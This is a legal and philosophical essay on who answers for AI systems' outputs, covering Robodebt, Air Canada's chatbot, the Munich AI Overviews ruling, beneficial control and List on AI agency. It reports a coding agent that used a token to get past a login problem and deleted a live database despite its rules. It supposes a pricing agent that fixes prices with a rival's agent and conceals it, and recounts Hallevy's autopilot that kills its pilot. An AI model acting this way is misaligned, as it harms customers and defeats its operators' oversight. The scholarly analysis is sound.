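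The consumer regulator sued the college in 2018, alleging systemic unconscionable conduct (Briggs 2024, *High Court clarifies principles governing unconscionable conduct and accessorial liability*). Australian law forbids businesses to engage in conduct that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable". The High Court found against the college. All seven judges agreed that exposing people to the risk was enough on the facts, according to JWS's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*. The college had removed existing safeguards, which helped the regulator's case because a company that removes a safeguard usually knows what it was for, while one that never had it may not have thought of the danger.

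Two of the judges explained the college's state of mind in terms close to Bant's. Justice Gordon, citing Bant's work, wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman preferred the phrase "systems liability" and reasoned that a claimant can prove a company's state of mind without evidence about responsible individuals. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, adds that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis, which would make a majority of four. But Bant is interpreting how judges received her own theory, and she acknowledges that the endorsement was partial and limited to the issues in the case.

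The case also differs from the lender's. It concerned a civil penalty for breaking a consumer law, not a crime, and the court found an individual, Wills, liable for being knowingly concerned in the college's conduct. He was chief operating officer of the parent company and, for part of the period, acting chief executive of the college. The judges therefore did not have to apply their reasoning to an organisation in which nobody knew what was happening.

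### Robodebt

Bant has tested her theory on Robodebt, a case in which many people said they had not known. Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from 2016 to 2020 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. By law, a person's benefits depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The scheme instead divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits in the second half. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even after she lost her job, and could demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

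Justice Murphy, the judge in a class action against the government, thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many welfare recipients do not have steady incomes. But he said that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was a different matter. Ministers later told a royal commission that their departments had not fully briefed them, and senior officials said they had lacked the knowledge or expertise to understand the system.

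Bant asks what the Commonwealth, the legal person that ran the scheme, knew and intended. The scheme raised debts automatically, relied on averaging, and targeted people who were on benefits because their incomes were insecure. Anyone who put these features together could see that the scheme would produce false debts. Since the scheme could not have run without them, Bant concludes that the Commonwealth knew it would accuse people falsely and chose to go ahead.

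Bant infers Robodebt's purpose from the rest of its design. The welfare agency had previously used averaging mainly as a first step before staff looked into the person's real income. Robodebt dropped that check and left recipients to disprove the debt, often with pay records from years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. The Commonwealth also removed a six-year time limit on claims and seized money without first going to a court or tribunal. When a tribunal reduced or cancelled a debt, the Commonwealth never appealed, and because only appeal decisions were public, other recipients did not hear of these successes. Bant thinks the real aim was to raise revenue, which the scheme could do only if many people were unable to contest false debts. She calls this purpose arguably "predatory".

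Her conclusion about knowledge is more convincing than her conclusion about purpose. A department might stop checking incomes and leave the work to recipients to save on staff, without wanting any of the debts to be false. Bant can reply that this explanation becomes less plausible the longer the scheme ran, since the government defended it for years and conceded only in November 2019 that averaging was unlawful. No court has tested her analysis, which she presents as a thought experiment. The Commonwealth settled the class action in November 2020 without admitting liability.

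### Air Canada's chatbot

Other rulings have treated an AI system's words as the company's own without relying on a theory of the corporate mind. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his trip. The airline then refused to pay. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), it argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

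The British Columbia tribunal rejected this defence and held that the airline was as responsible for what its chatbot told customers as for the rest of its website. Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but no intention to mislead. Pintarich had also relied on a message that no employee had checked, but lost, partly because the legal question was different. The Australian judges had to decide whether an official had exercised a statutory power, while the Canadian tribunal had to decide whether a business had been careful about what it told its customers.

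Schneier supports the result with an argument like Diamantis's. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in those summaries. If it could escape liability by using AI instead, it would have a reason to replace its writers even if the AI made more mistakes.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court considered AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI generates alongside search results. Two affiliated publishers objected to the overviews that appeared when someone searched for their online shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. None of the web pages it cited made that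 link, and the source it listed first, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

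Google argued that it was only running a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine operator has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, and Google said the complaints had not shown one. It also argued that users could see the links and knew they should not trust AI-generated information blindly. After the ruling, Google told The Decoder that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

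The judges held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they contained evaluations of the search results in new words and under new headings, as well as claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. The judges said search engines get special treatment because people could not use the internet without them and their operators cannot readily check what strangers publish. They found that neither reason applied to the overviews, since users could still find their way with ordinary links and Google could compare an overview with the pages it drew on.

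Users' ability to check the links did not help Google either, because an overview reads as a complete answer and does not indicate that it may be unreliable. The judges were also concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, someone defamed by a less obvious falsehood in an overview might have no remedy, because none of the websites had made the claim.

The court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that tend toward the same conclusion under different branches of German law. The Hamm court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which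 may therefore address the question.

The Munich ruling (LG München I) supports the view that an output can be a company's own statement, but it does not show that the company had a state of mind. The publishers did not have to prove fault, because German law allows the victim of such an interference to stop whoever caused it. The judges observed that the overview was the result of an algorithm and did not express a conviction anyone had formed, so they gave Google's freedom of expression less weight. They attributed the words to Google because it controlled the system and because of how the overview would look to an ordinary user, which is close to Justice Kerr's test in *Pintarich*. The ruling would be little help to a prosecutor who had to prove that Google meant to deceive anyone.

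### Outputs that nobody wanted

An organisation may adopt a system for a lawful purpose and get an output that it neither wanted nor foresaw. Google, for example, runs its overviews to answer searches, not to accuse publishers of fraud. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the overviews contained mistakes. If that figure is right, the system does not "always or usually" produce false statements, so on Bant's own test Google did not intend them. Google intended to publish overviews, but it does not follow that it intended what a particular overview said.

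Bant's theory is also easier to apply to a recipe than to a trained model. The steps of a recipe are written down, and so was Robodebt's rule of dividing by 26. The lender may have nobody who can say which combination of facts led its model to refuse a particular applicant, and it can run the model without knowing. If an organisation knows only what is implicit in the features that make its system work, the lender knows that its model scores applicants but may not know that the model disadvantages one ethnic group.

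A further difficulty is that the answer can depend on how a court describes the system. A false accusation in AI Overviews looks like an accident if the court describes them as a system for answering questions, but like part of the design if it describes them as a system for publishing unchecked claims about businesses. Bant recognises that a court has to choose how generally to describe a system, but both descriptions are accurate, and each side will prefer the one that helps it.

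Bant's best reply is that the longer an organisation keeps running a system after learning of a problem, the harder it is to believe that the results are a mistake. She cites a 2022 case in which an Australian judge accepted that a coding error had led a financial company, AMP, to charge fees for no service, but held that AMP's failure to notice and correct the error made it more blameworthy. The Munich judges likewise pointed out that Google had not checked the overview against its sources even after the publishers complained. If the lender learns in March that its model refuses applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as others with the same finances, and is still running the model unchanged in December, it can hardly call the December refusals accidental.

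But this reply does not cover the refusals before March, because what the lender learned later is not evidence of what it knew at the time. It also barely applies to a harm that happens only once. When the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database, there had been no earlier deletions to learn from.

Warnings are also less informative when a system's errors differ from one another. Robodebt repeatedly made the same mistake, so each complaint was evidence about the next debt. Google cannot infer from a complaint about an overview that defames two German publishers that another will falsely identify the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, as happened in a case Schneier mentions. But Google does know that some of its overviews will be false. Whether it is reckless to keep publishing overviews depends on how serious the errors are and what Google could reasonably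 do to prevent them, and people can disagree about both.

An organisation that carries on after even a specific warning shows that it accepted the result, but not always that it aimed at it. The lender may keep its model because it is profitable and not care who gets refused. That could be enough to break a law against knowingly rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, if a court accepts that the model's refusals are because of ethnicity. It would not be enough for an offence that requires a purpose to exclude them, unless the court also accepts Bant's step from what a system usually does to what its owner intends.

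Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, identifies two gaps in accountability that may remain. In one, everyone behind the system took reasonable care but it caused unforeseeable harm. In the other, an offence requires an intent or knowledge that neither the company nor anyone in it had. He expects both to be rare, because harm can usually be traced to a failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. Where there was no such failure, a company that corrects each error as soon as it learns of it has shown no bad state of mind, even if new errors keep appearing. A legislature that wanted the company to pay for these errors would have to make it liable regardless of what it knew or intended.

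## The view that an AI system should be treated like an employee

Employers already have to pay for many wrongs their employees commit, regardless of what the employers knew or intended. If a courier company's driver hits a cyclist while looking at her phone, the company has to compensate him, even if it trained her well and forbade phones at the wheel. Some lawyers would extend this rule, vicarious liability, to software. The online lender would then answer for its model's refusals as it would for a loan officer's, and a court would not have to work out what the lender itself knew. But the court would have to find that the model itself had done something wrong, and it is strange to apply that idea to software.

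### Why there has to be a wrong

A company is vicariously liable only if it has the right kind of relationship with the person who caused the harm, that person committed a wrong, and the wrong is closely enough linked to the work. The American Law Institute's *Restatements* summarise American common law for judges. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* includes the Institute's rule that an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment.

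If the courier's driver was careful and the cyclist swerved into her path, she did nothing wrong and the company has nothing to answer for. If she had taken the van to visit a friend in another city, the company could argue that she was acting outside the scope of her work, on what lawyers call a "frolic" of her own. Merely disobeying an order would not usually put her outside that scope.

A court could fairly easily find that a company had put a system to work and that an output was part of the system's task. It would be harder for the court to find a wrong, because a wrong is a breach of a duty and software owes no duties. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, points out that if a machine causes harm through learned behaviour, and no designer or user was at fault, the harm looks in law like the result of a natural event. The victim would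 then bear the loss, as a car's owner does when a storm blows a tree onto the car.

If software driving a courier company's van cuts a corner and hits a cyclist, a court can ask whether a human driver who cut the corner in the same way would have been careless. If the human would have been, the court can treat the software's output as if a person had chosen it, and make the company pay. If the court refuses to make this comparison, the software has committed no wrong, and the cyclist has to prove that somebody at the company was careless, for example in testing the van. So anyone who wants vicarious liability for AI has to say whether an output can count as a decision. It can count as one for this purpose without the court believing that the software chose to cut the corner.

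The comparison works best where the wrong lies in outward conduct. Huberman notes that tort law holds people to an objective standard of care and does not judge their character or their lack of concern for others. Fraud, however, depends on the speaker's state of mind. A shop assistant who tells a customer that a sofa is fireproof commits fraud only if she knows that it is not, or does not care whether it is. If a chatbot generates the same sentence, the court has to imagine a human assistant and decide what she believed.

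### The beneficial-control test

Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, starts with a case that existing law can handle. Retailers who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace agreed to stop competing on price and programmed their algorithms to match each other's prices. American prosecutors had no trouble bringing charges, because employees had planned the collusion and *respondeat superior* attributed it to the retailers as well.

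The rule fails when no employee did anything wrong. A system that learns from data may find a harmful method that nobody wrote or foresaw. Even when the code is faulty, a whole team may have written it, and each line may have been necessary but not sufficient to cause the harm. The programmers may also work for a vendor rather than the company that uses the system.

Diamantis therefore returns to the reasons for making employers answer for their employees. One is prevention, because an employer can train, supervise and dismiss its staff. Another is fairness, because an employer that profits from its employees' work should also bear the costs. He regards the usual conditions of *respondeat superior* as rough proxies for control and benefit. An employee acting within the scope of her job is probably under the company's control, and one who intends to benefit the company probably does. Software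 has no job description and no intentions, so Diamantis would have courts ask about control and benefit directly. Under his beneficial-control test, an algorithm's conduct is a company's own act if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it.

A company's control over an algorithm depends on four powers: to design it, switch it off, modify it and override its decisions. No single power is decisive, but the more of them a company has, the more control it has. Indirect power also counts, such as enough legal or economic influence to make another company act. Several companies can control the same algorithm.

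Diamantis requires both control and benefit because either condition alone would hold too many parties responsible. A social media company controls its platform completely, but he thinks it would be unfair to hold it responsible whenever a user sends abuse or steals someone's identity, if the company runs the platform responsibly and does not profit from the misuse. If benefit alone were enough, the result would be odder still, because people who use a search engine would have to answer for it. Some economists think the average user values internet search at $17,500, while estimates of what Google earns from each user range from about $10 to $359. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes an American case, *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which the court took a similar view of human agents. A sponsor had given $8,000 to a website and presumably expected some publicity in return, but it was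 not liable for what the site's operator published because it had no right to control him.

Diamantis applies the test to two deaths. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Arizona, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Uber had designed the car's software, monitored and modified it, and could stop or override it, so under the test running her over was Uber's own act. In 2015 a robot at a Michigan car parts factory entered an area where it should not have been and crushed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, benefited from the robot but had apparently not designed it, and it is unclear whether the company could modify, stop or override it. If it could not, her death was not Ventra's act, and her husband would have to bring his claim against whichever company built or maintained the robot. If no company had those powers,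 he could argue that a Ventra employee was at fault for authorising a robot that nobody could stop.

The test partly avoids the difficulty about duties. Uber has duties even though its software has none, so once the car's movement counts as Uber's own act, a court can ask whether Uber breached a duty. But the test settles only whose act it was. Where the law also requires fault, a claimant or prosecutor still has to prove it by another theory, such as the extended corporate mind. Diamantis considers this an advantage because he accepts the common criticism that *respondeat superior* is a poor measure of a company's fault, and he does not want companies to pay for every accident.

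### Employed algorithms

Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, keeps the conditions of substantial control and substantial benefit but draws a stronger conclusion. A company that meets both "employs" the algorithm and should be liable for any civil or criminal harm it causes, "just as if the algorithm were a human employee". Claimants and prosecutors could then use the existing rules for employees.

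Those rules cover an employee's state of mind as well as her acts, so a court applying them to an algorithm would have to decide what wrong a person would have committed by producing the same output. Diamantis's earlier test did not require that comparison, because it treated the conduct as the company's from the start.

### A pricing agent that the retailer cannot retrain

Suppose a garden furniture retailer licenses an AI agent to set its online prices. The retailer can switch the agent off, but only the vendor can retrain it. In May, the agent messages a rival shop's agent and proposes that neither shop discount parasols before August. The other agent accepts, and customers pay more all summer. Nobody at the retailer saw the messages.

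The retailer clearly benefited, since it kept the extra profit, but its control over the agent is less clear. It did not design the agent and cannot modify it, but it can switch it off, and it can also override it if staff can replace individual prices by hand. The outcome could then depend on the retailer's size. A national chain that is the vendor's biggest customer can probably insist on retraining, while a family shop that accepted the standard terms cannot. A court would probably find that the chain had acted through the agent, but could decide either way about the family shop. The vendor has more control than either of them, but whether it benefits enough may depend on whether it charges a flat fee or takes a share of the extra profit.

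Under the beneficial-control test, these findings would establish only that the chain sent the message. Price-fixing requires an agreement, so the customers would still need a legal theory under which the chain had agreed to something. The same findings would also make the agent an employed algorithm, and a court that treated it as an employee would ask what a pricing manager would have done by sending that message. A manager who sent it would have fixed prices, so the chain would be liable, just as the New York Central Railroad was for the rebate its traffic managers arranged.

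If the agents had exchanged no messages, each might still have learned from experience that the other matched every discount, and so stopped offering discounts. Customers would pay the same high prices, but the comparison with an employee would now give the retailer a defence. A human manager who watches a rival and concludes that price cuts are unprofitable has normally broken no competition law, because she has made no agreement with anyone. Treating software like an employee ensures that a company is no better off using software than using staff, but it does not make the company liable for harm that would be lawful if a person had caused it. This kind of harm may matter more if software can keep prices high without an agreement more reliably than people can.

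### Why most models fail

In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets out three criteria for judging any rule on liability for AI. The rule should create efficient incentives for those who develop or deploy algorithms and just results for their victims. It should have a realistic chance of adoption. It should also promote values that matter in programming, such as explainability (the ability to say why a system produced a particular output). He finds that most of the available liability models fail to meet these demanding criteria.

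Diamantis's 2021 arguments against the alternatives show how a rule can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Courts could keep applying the present law, but victims would get nothing whenever no employee was at fault. Liability without fault would compensate more victims, but Diamantis fears that it would discourage innovation, and a court would still have to decide whose algorithm it was. Legislators could make algorithms legal persons, but he thinks they are unlikely to do so soon, and an algorithm has no money to pay damages and cannot be imprisoned.

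The beneficial-control test has its own problem with explainability, because a company that answers only for algorithms it controls has a reason to give up control. The family shop might prefer a contract under which it could not adjust the agent or inspect its logs, leaving it unable to explain a price to a customer who complained. Diamantis worries about such manoeuvres, so he rejects fixed thresholds, which a company could arrange to fall just below. He expects judges to recognise the manoeuvres if they apply a flexible standard that counts indirect power. That is plausible for a chain that gives up control on purpose, but it helps less with a small shop that never had a choice of terms.

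### Whether software can be an agent

In law, agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, under the other's control. Desai (2026) compares this definition with computer scientists' use of "agent" for software that perceives the world and acts on a user's instructions. Such software does not agree to anything, at least in the legal sense. Powell reports in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the *Restatement*'s commentary explicitly excludes software as either an agent or a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

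DeMott explains that a principal or agent must be able to hold legal rights and owe duties. A program can do neither, so agency law treats it like a typewriter or a fax machine. Its user is bound by what it does, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. She adds that the user cannot disown a malfunction as an employer could disown an employee's frolic.

Treating software as a tool can be harsher on companies than treating it as an employee, because a company can argue that an employee strayed outside its work. The coding agent at PocketOS was supposed to be working in a test environment when it deleted the live database. If a customer had sued over lost bookings, PocketOS could have made that argument only if the agent counted as an employee. But DeMott's rule is mainly useful for transactions, such as an order that a program places by mistake. Someone injured by a tool must normally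 prove that its user was careless, and the reason for turning to vicarious liability was to spare victims that task.

The law may not always exclude software from agency. Powell observes that the *Restatement* qualifies its description of programs with the words "at present", and believes that its drafters had in mind simple programs that follow fixed instructions. He would recognise systems that can cope with unforeseen situations as persons under agency law. Huberman instead proposes a new category of "pure legal agents", whose conduct can make their deployers liable although they are not legal persons.

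In Roman law, a slave was not a legal person, but a master who gave him a fund to trade with was liable for his dealings, to an extent that depended on what the master had authorised. This is a partial precedent for making one party answer for another that has no legal standing, but it does not show that software can commit a wrong, because slaves were human beings who could make promises and tell lies.

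Diamantis (2021) argues that a company acts through an algorithm much as a person acts with her hand, which nobody considers a separate agent, so his view does not require software to be an agent. He also points out that judges created *respondeat superior* and could extend it. The definition of agency is therefore a serious obstacle to claiming that AI systems really are agents in law, but a weaker one to asking courts only to treat them as if they were employees.

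Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, objects to the employee comparison for almost the opposite reason. A human employee may depart from the company's plans, but an AI system's conduct is inseparable from the way the company designed it. Brady would therefore treat the system as part of the company. This approach suits a model that the lender trained on its own records, but not the retailer's pricing agent, which somebody else designed.

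### Divided control and the missing standard of care

One company may design a system, while others own it, use it, run it on their hardware and update it. Diamantis concedes that proving who controlled what will be expensive, and that it will be hard to predict how much control a judge will consider substantial. He replies that rigid rules would cause worse errors, and that a victim can sue more than one company. The option to sue more than one company helps the parasol buyers find a defendant, but it does not settle how the retailer and the vendor should split the damages. The employment analogy is little help with this, since it fits best where a worker has one employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, American job applicants are suing a vendor of hiring software as an agent of the employers who used it, but the alleged agent is the vendor, not its software.

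A court that compares software with a person also needs to know how well the software should have performed. Suppose the driverless van has half as many accidents as human drivers, but brakes suddenly for a shadow that no human would mistake for an obstacle, and a motorcyclist runs into it. The van fell short of the standard of a careful driver, but the company can say that the motorcyclist was safer with the van on the road than with a human driver.

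For the clearer cases, Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should allow negligence claims for economic or emotional injury when a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A message proposing to fix prices would seem to qualify. Ramakrishnan would also extend the malfunction doctrine from product liability to negligence. This doctrine lets a claimant rely on the fact that a product failed, without identifying the defect. It might help the motorcyclist, because braking for a shadow looks like a malfunction. It is less useful where people disagree about what the system should have done, and some lawyers would compare the system with other systems instead of with a person.

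Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, warns against "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that existing liability law cannot handle AI because AI is uniquely disruptive. Human drivers also make errors that nobody can predict or explain. Courts still judge those errors against a shared idea of what a careful driver does, but no such idea exists yet for a pricing agent.

### Agents that can avoid detection

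Supporters of vicarious liability expect it to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, but prevention may be harder with very capable AI agents. Suppose the pricing agent pursues whatever is best for the retailer. If the retailer would have to pay for price-fixing, the agent has a reason not to fix prices. But the retailer pays only if someone finds out, so an agent that is good at concealment may serve it best by colluding in secret. The agent also faces no penalty itself, whereas a human manager would have to consider that she could be sued or prosecuted.

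An agent that takes the retailer's liability into account must also be able to predict which actions are illegal. Its developers could instead use that ability to make it refuse those actions. Concealing price-fixing would not get around this constraint, because concealment lowers the retailer's expected liability but does not make price-fixing any less illegal. On this argument, building agents to follow the law would constrain them at least as well as holding companies liable, and probably better.

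This is a good reason to build law-abiding agents, but not to give up vicarious liability. Law-abiding agents cost money to build and test, and they may turn down profitable opportunities. A company has more reason to choose one if it will have to pay for the wrongs of an agent that breaks the law. Law-abiding agents will sometimes fail too, as the one at PocketOS did despite its explicit safety rules, and their victims will need somebody to compensate them. But a company will be held liable only if someone detects the wrong, and customers will not sue over the price of parasols if they never learn why it was so high that summer.

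## The view that some AI systems make decisions of their own

Some philosophers and lawyers think that certain AI systems really do choose, whereas a court that applied the employee comparison would only be pretending that software had chosen. If that view is right, the pricing agent that proposed keeping parasols at full price decided to do so, much as a company decides to close a branch. That wouldn't mean anyone should blame, sue or punish the agent, and several people who accept that AI systems can act for themselves are much more cautious about those steps.

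### Agency without a human mind

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, starts with companies. He defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with what it represents. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. The definition doesn't require a brain or feelings, so a company can meet it. A supermarket chain may have figures showing that a rival is taking its customers, a plan to win them back, and the power to cut its prices.

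List argues that describing what a company believes and wants is more than shorthand for what its managers believe and want. Economists explain what firms do, and political scientists explain what states do, by treating them as rational actors with goals. According to List, if a property is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, that is a provisional reason to believe that the thing has it, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. This doesn't make every group an agent. Ascribing a common goal to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street explains nothing, and when workers go on strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

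List thinks that some AI systems are agents for the same reason. It is hard to explain what the coding agent at PocketOS did without saying it tried to get past a login problem, registered that a token would give it access, and used the token. The online lender's model is a weaker candidate because, although it represents an applicant's chance of repaying, it doesn't seem to pursue anything. List limits his claim to systems that act fairly independently where the stakes are significant, and accepts that simpler systems may be best viewed as advanced tools. Ferguson's comparison to a hammer could therefore suit the lender's model even if it suits the coding agent poorly.

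One objection is that talk of goals can be useful without being true. A chess player may predict a program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something is an intentional system if treating it as one reliably predicts what it does. List regards successful prediction only as good evidence that something is an intentional system, because on his account it must actually have the states attributed to it. This makes his claim harder to establish, since somebody would have to find out what a system was aiming at. It also means that observers could be wrong about a system even when they predict its behavior well.

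Supporters of the tool view say that deciding means weighing reasons, an objection that List's definition doesn't fully answer. An agent can pursue a goal efficiently without asking whether it should. List agrees that asking that question takes a further ability, but he requires this ability for responsibility rather than for agency.

### The discursive dilemma

Companies are a helpful model only if a company's decisions are more than the decisions of its members. A critic may say they are not, because a group can act only if its members act. Theorists of group agency answer with a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma.

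Suppose the lender sends difficult applications to a committee of three. Its rule is to grant a loan if the applicant's income is adequate and her credit history is clean, and otherwise to refuse. The members judge one application as follows.

| | Income adequate? | History clean? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

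Each member has applied the rule correctly, but the majority's answers are inconsistent with it. If the committee votes only on the loan, it refuses but can't give the applicant a reason, because most members think her income is adequate and most think her history is clean. If it votes on the two conditions and then applies the rule, its reasons are consistent, but it grants a loan that two of its three members would refuse.

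A committee that reasons from the conditions can therefore reach different decisions even when each member's opinion about the loan stays the same. If Ben and Carla had both rejected the applicant's income and accepted her history, each would still have wanted to refuse the loan. But the majority would have found her income inadequate, so the committee would have refused it. The committee's decision depends on the members' judgements about the conditions taken together, so counting who favours the loan is not enough to work it out.

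The committee can even grant a loan that every member would refuse. Suppose the rule also requires proof of identity, and each member thinks a different one of the three conditions is not met. Each condition still has two votes out of three, so the committee grants the loan. List points out that in extreme cases like this, where no member shares the group's view, it may not be plausible to hold members responsible for what the group then does.

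This shows that a group's decision can differ from every member's own verdict, but it doesn't show that the group has a mind, since a spreadsheet could count the votes and apply the rule. It also doesn't show that the members are blameless. They may have adopted the procedure knowing it could produce such results, and any of them could have objected before the lender paid out the money.

The dilemma doesn't carry over directly to a model, because a model has no members whose votes it combines. A model trained on records of who repaid, for example, doesn't combine votes. But software can reproduce the dilemma in special cases. The lender could train one program on the committee's majority findings about income and another on its majority findings about credit histories, then combine their outputs under the rule. The software might then grant loans that most of the committee would refuse.

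A reviewer of List's article suggested that his claim about AI was therefore weaker than his claim about groups. List replied that the claim about groups needs the formal result because members' attitudes determine what the group thinks, so one might suspect that the group's decisions are really the members' own. People design and start an AI system, but their attitudes don't determine its outputs in that way. He compares these people to parents, who help to make their children who they are but don't normally answer for what those children do as adults.

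List is right that a model's output need not be any person's decision, but that doesn't make it a decision, since the damage done by a hailstorm isn't any person's decision either. In the committee's case, the votes are clearly decisions made for reasons, and the puzzle is whose decision the result is. With a model, it may be obvious that no individual chose the output, but people dispute whether the output is a decision at all. The dilemma can't settle that dispute, so the argument that AI systems make decisions has to rest on the conditions for agency.

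### Fitness to be held responsible

A dog that smells a sausage, wants it and takes it from the table meets List's definition of an agent, but nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible for theft. List adds three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency:** the agent can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it.
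- **Control:** it has the control needed to choose between its options.

He rejects the idea that something can be responsible for a harm merely because nobody else would answer for it. A hurricane may cause enormous damage for which few people are to blame, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

List thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, since many have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the company may do. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for organisations that people can challenge with moral reasons and that can give reasons in return. If a customer complains that the lender's cut-off is unfair to people who missed payments while in hospital, the lender can consider the complaint and change its policy.

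But the lender can do this only because its staff can. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents differ too much for corporate moral responsibility to be a suitable model for AI. List answers that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, and that a machine could do so by some other mechanism. This is coherent, but it makes the comparison less useful. A company is evidence that something other than a human being can respond to reasons, but only when people inside it understand them, so it is not evidence that a machine can do so without people.

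List did not claim in 2021 that any existing AI system was conversable. He described two ways of building moral agency into a system. Developers could program moral rules into it, which would make its conduct easier to check in advance, but moral norms are extremely difficult to codify. They could instead train it on examples of good decisions, which might bring it closer to human judgement but would make the system harder to verify.

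Current language models can discuss right and wrong fluently, which makes it more plausible that they meet part of the first condition. But List also requires an agent to respond to its moral judgements. The agent at PocketOS listed the principles it had violated, but only after deleting the database. People also break rules they accept, so one failure doesn't prove that an agent can't follow reasons. A better test would be whether the agent usually holds back when given a good reason not to do something, including in situations its developers didn't prepare it for.

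Another objection is that developers control an AI system's goals by shaping them. Even a system that acts on its moral judgements may therefore have an excuse, like a person whom somebody has secretly manipulated into wanting to steal. The excuse is stronger the more closely the developers determined what the system would want. If they gave it only broad aims and it worked out the rest, it would be more like someone with a strict upbringing, which we don't usually accept as an excuse.

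### A licence for high-stakes systems

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Money or insurance might have to back this responsibility so that victims can collect compensation. Where making the system a moral agent is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which its owner or operator pays for any harm it does, even if they are not at fault.

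Suppose a hospital wants to use software that adjusts patients' drug doses without waiting for a doctor. It would have to persuade the regulator that the software is a responsible moral agent, or show that somebody, such as the hospital or the manufacturer, has accepted liability. Almost every hospital would choose the second option, because buying insurance is far easier than proving that software is a moral agent. The proposal might therefore work as a compulsory insurance scheme, and the regulator would rarely have to decide whether the software made decisions of its own.

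*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group that accepts it can fill a gap in responsibility only if there is an independent justification for holding that group responsible. This second objection is strong if the aim is to find someone to blame, because agreeing to pay doesn't make the hospital blameworthy if it took every reasonable precaution. It is weaker if the aim is to compensate patients, since insurers regularly pay for harm they had no part in causing.

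### Prosecuting an AI system

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, described three models of criminal liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In one, perpetration via another, the AI system is an innocent instrument, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal, and only the programmer or user who directed it is guilty.

The natural-probable-consequence model covers people who did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it. In Hallevy's example, a pilot tries to abandon a mission because of a storm, and the automatic pilot kills him because it treats this as a threat to the mission. A programmer who had no criminal purpose could be guilty only of an offence of negligence. A programmer who had built the system to commit a different crime could also be guilty of the killing, as if he had intended it.

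The system itself commits the crime only in the direct liability model. Hallevy argues that a system can have knowledge if it takes in facts and processes them, and intent if it has an aim. Few offences require hatred or any other feeling. He adapts human punishments to AI systems, so a court could delete a system instead of executing it, or put it out of use for a time instead of imprisoning it. The system's guilt would not clear the people behind it, who could still be guilty under one of the other models.

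Hallevy's tests for knowledge and intent resemble List's conditions for agency, but they don't require the system to understand that anything is wrong. A prosecutor doesn't usually have to prove that a thief thought about morality. But English and American criminal law excuses young children and some people who are too ill to know that they are doing wrong. A system that has no notion of wrongdoing seems closer to these people than to an ordinary thief.

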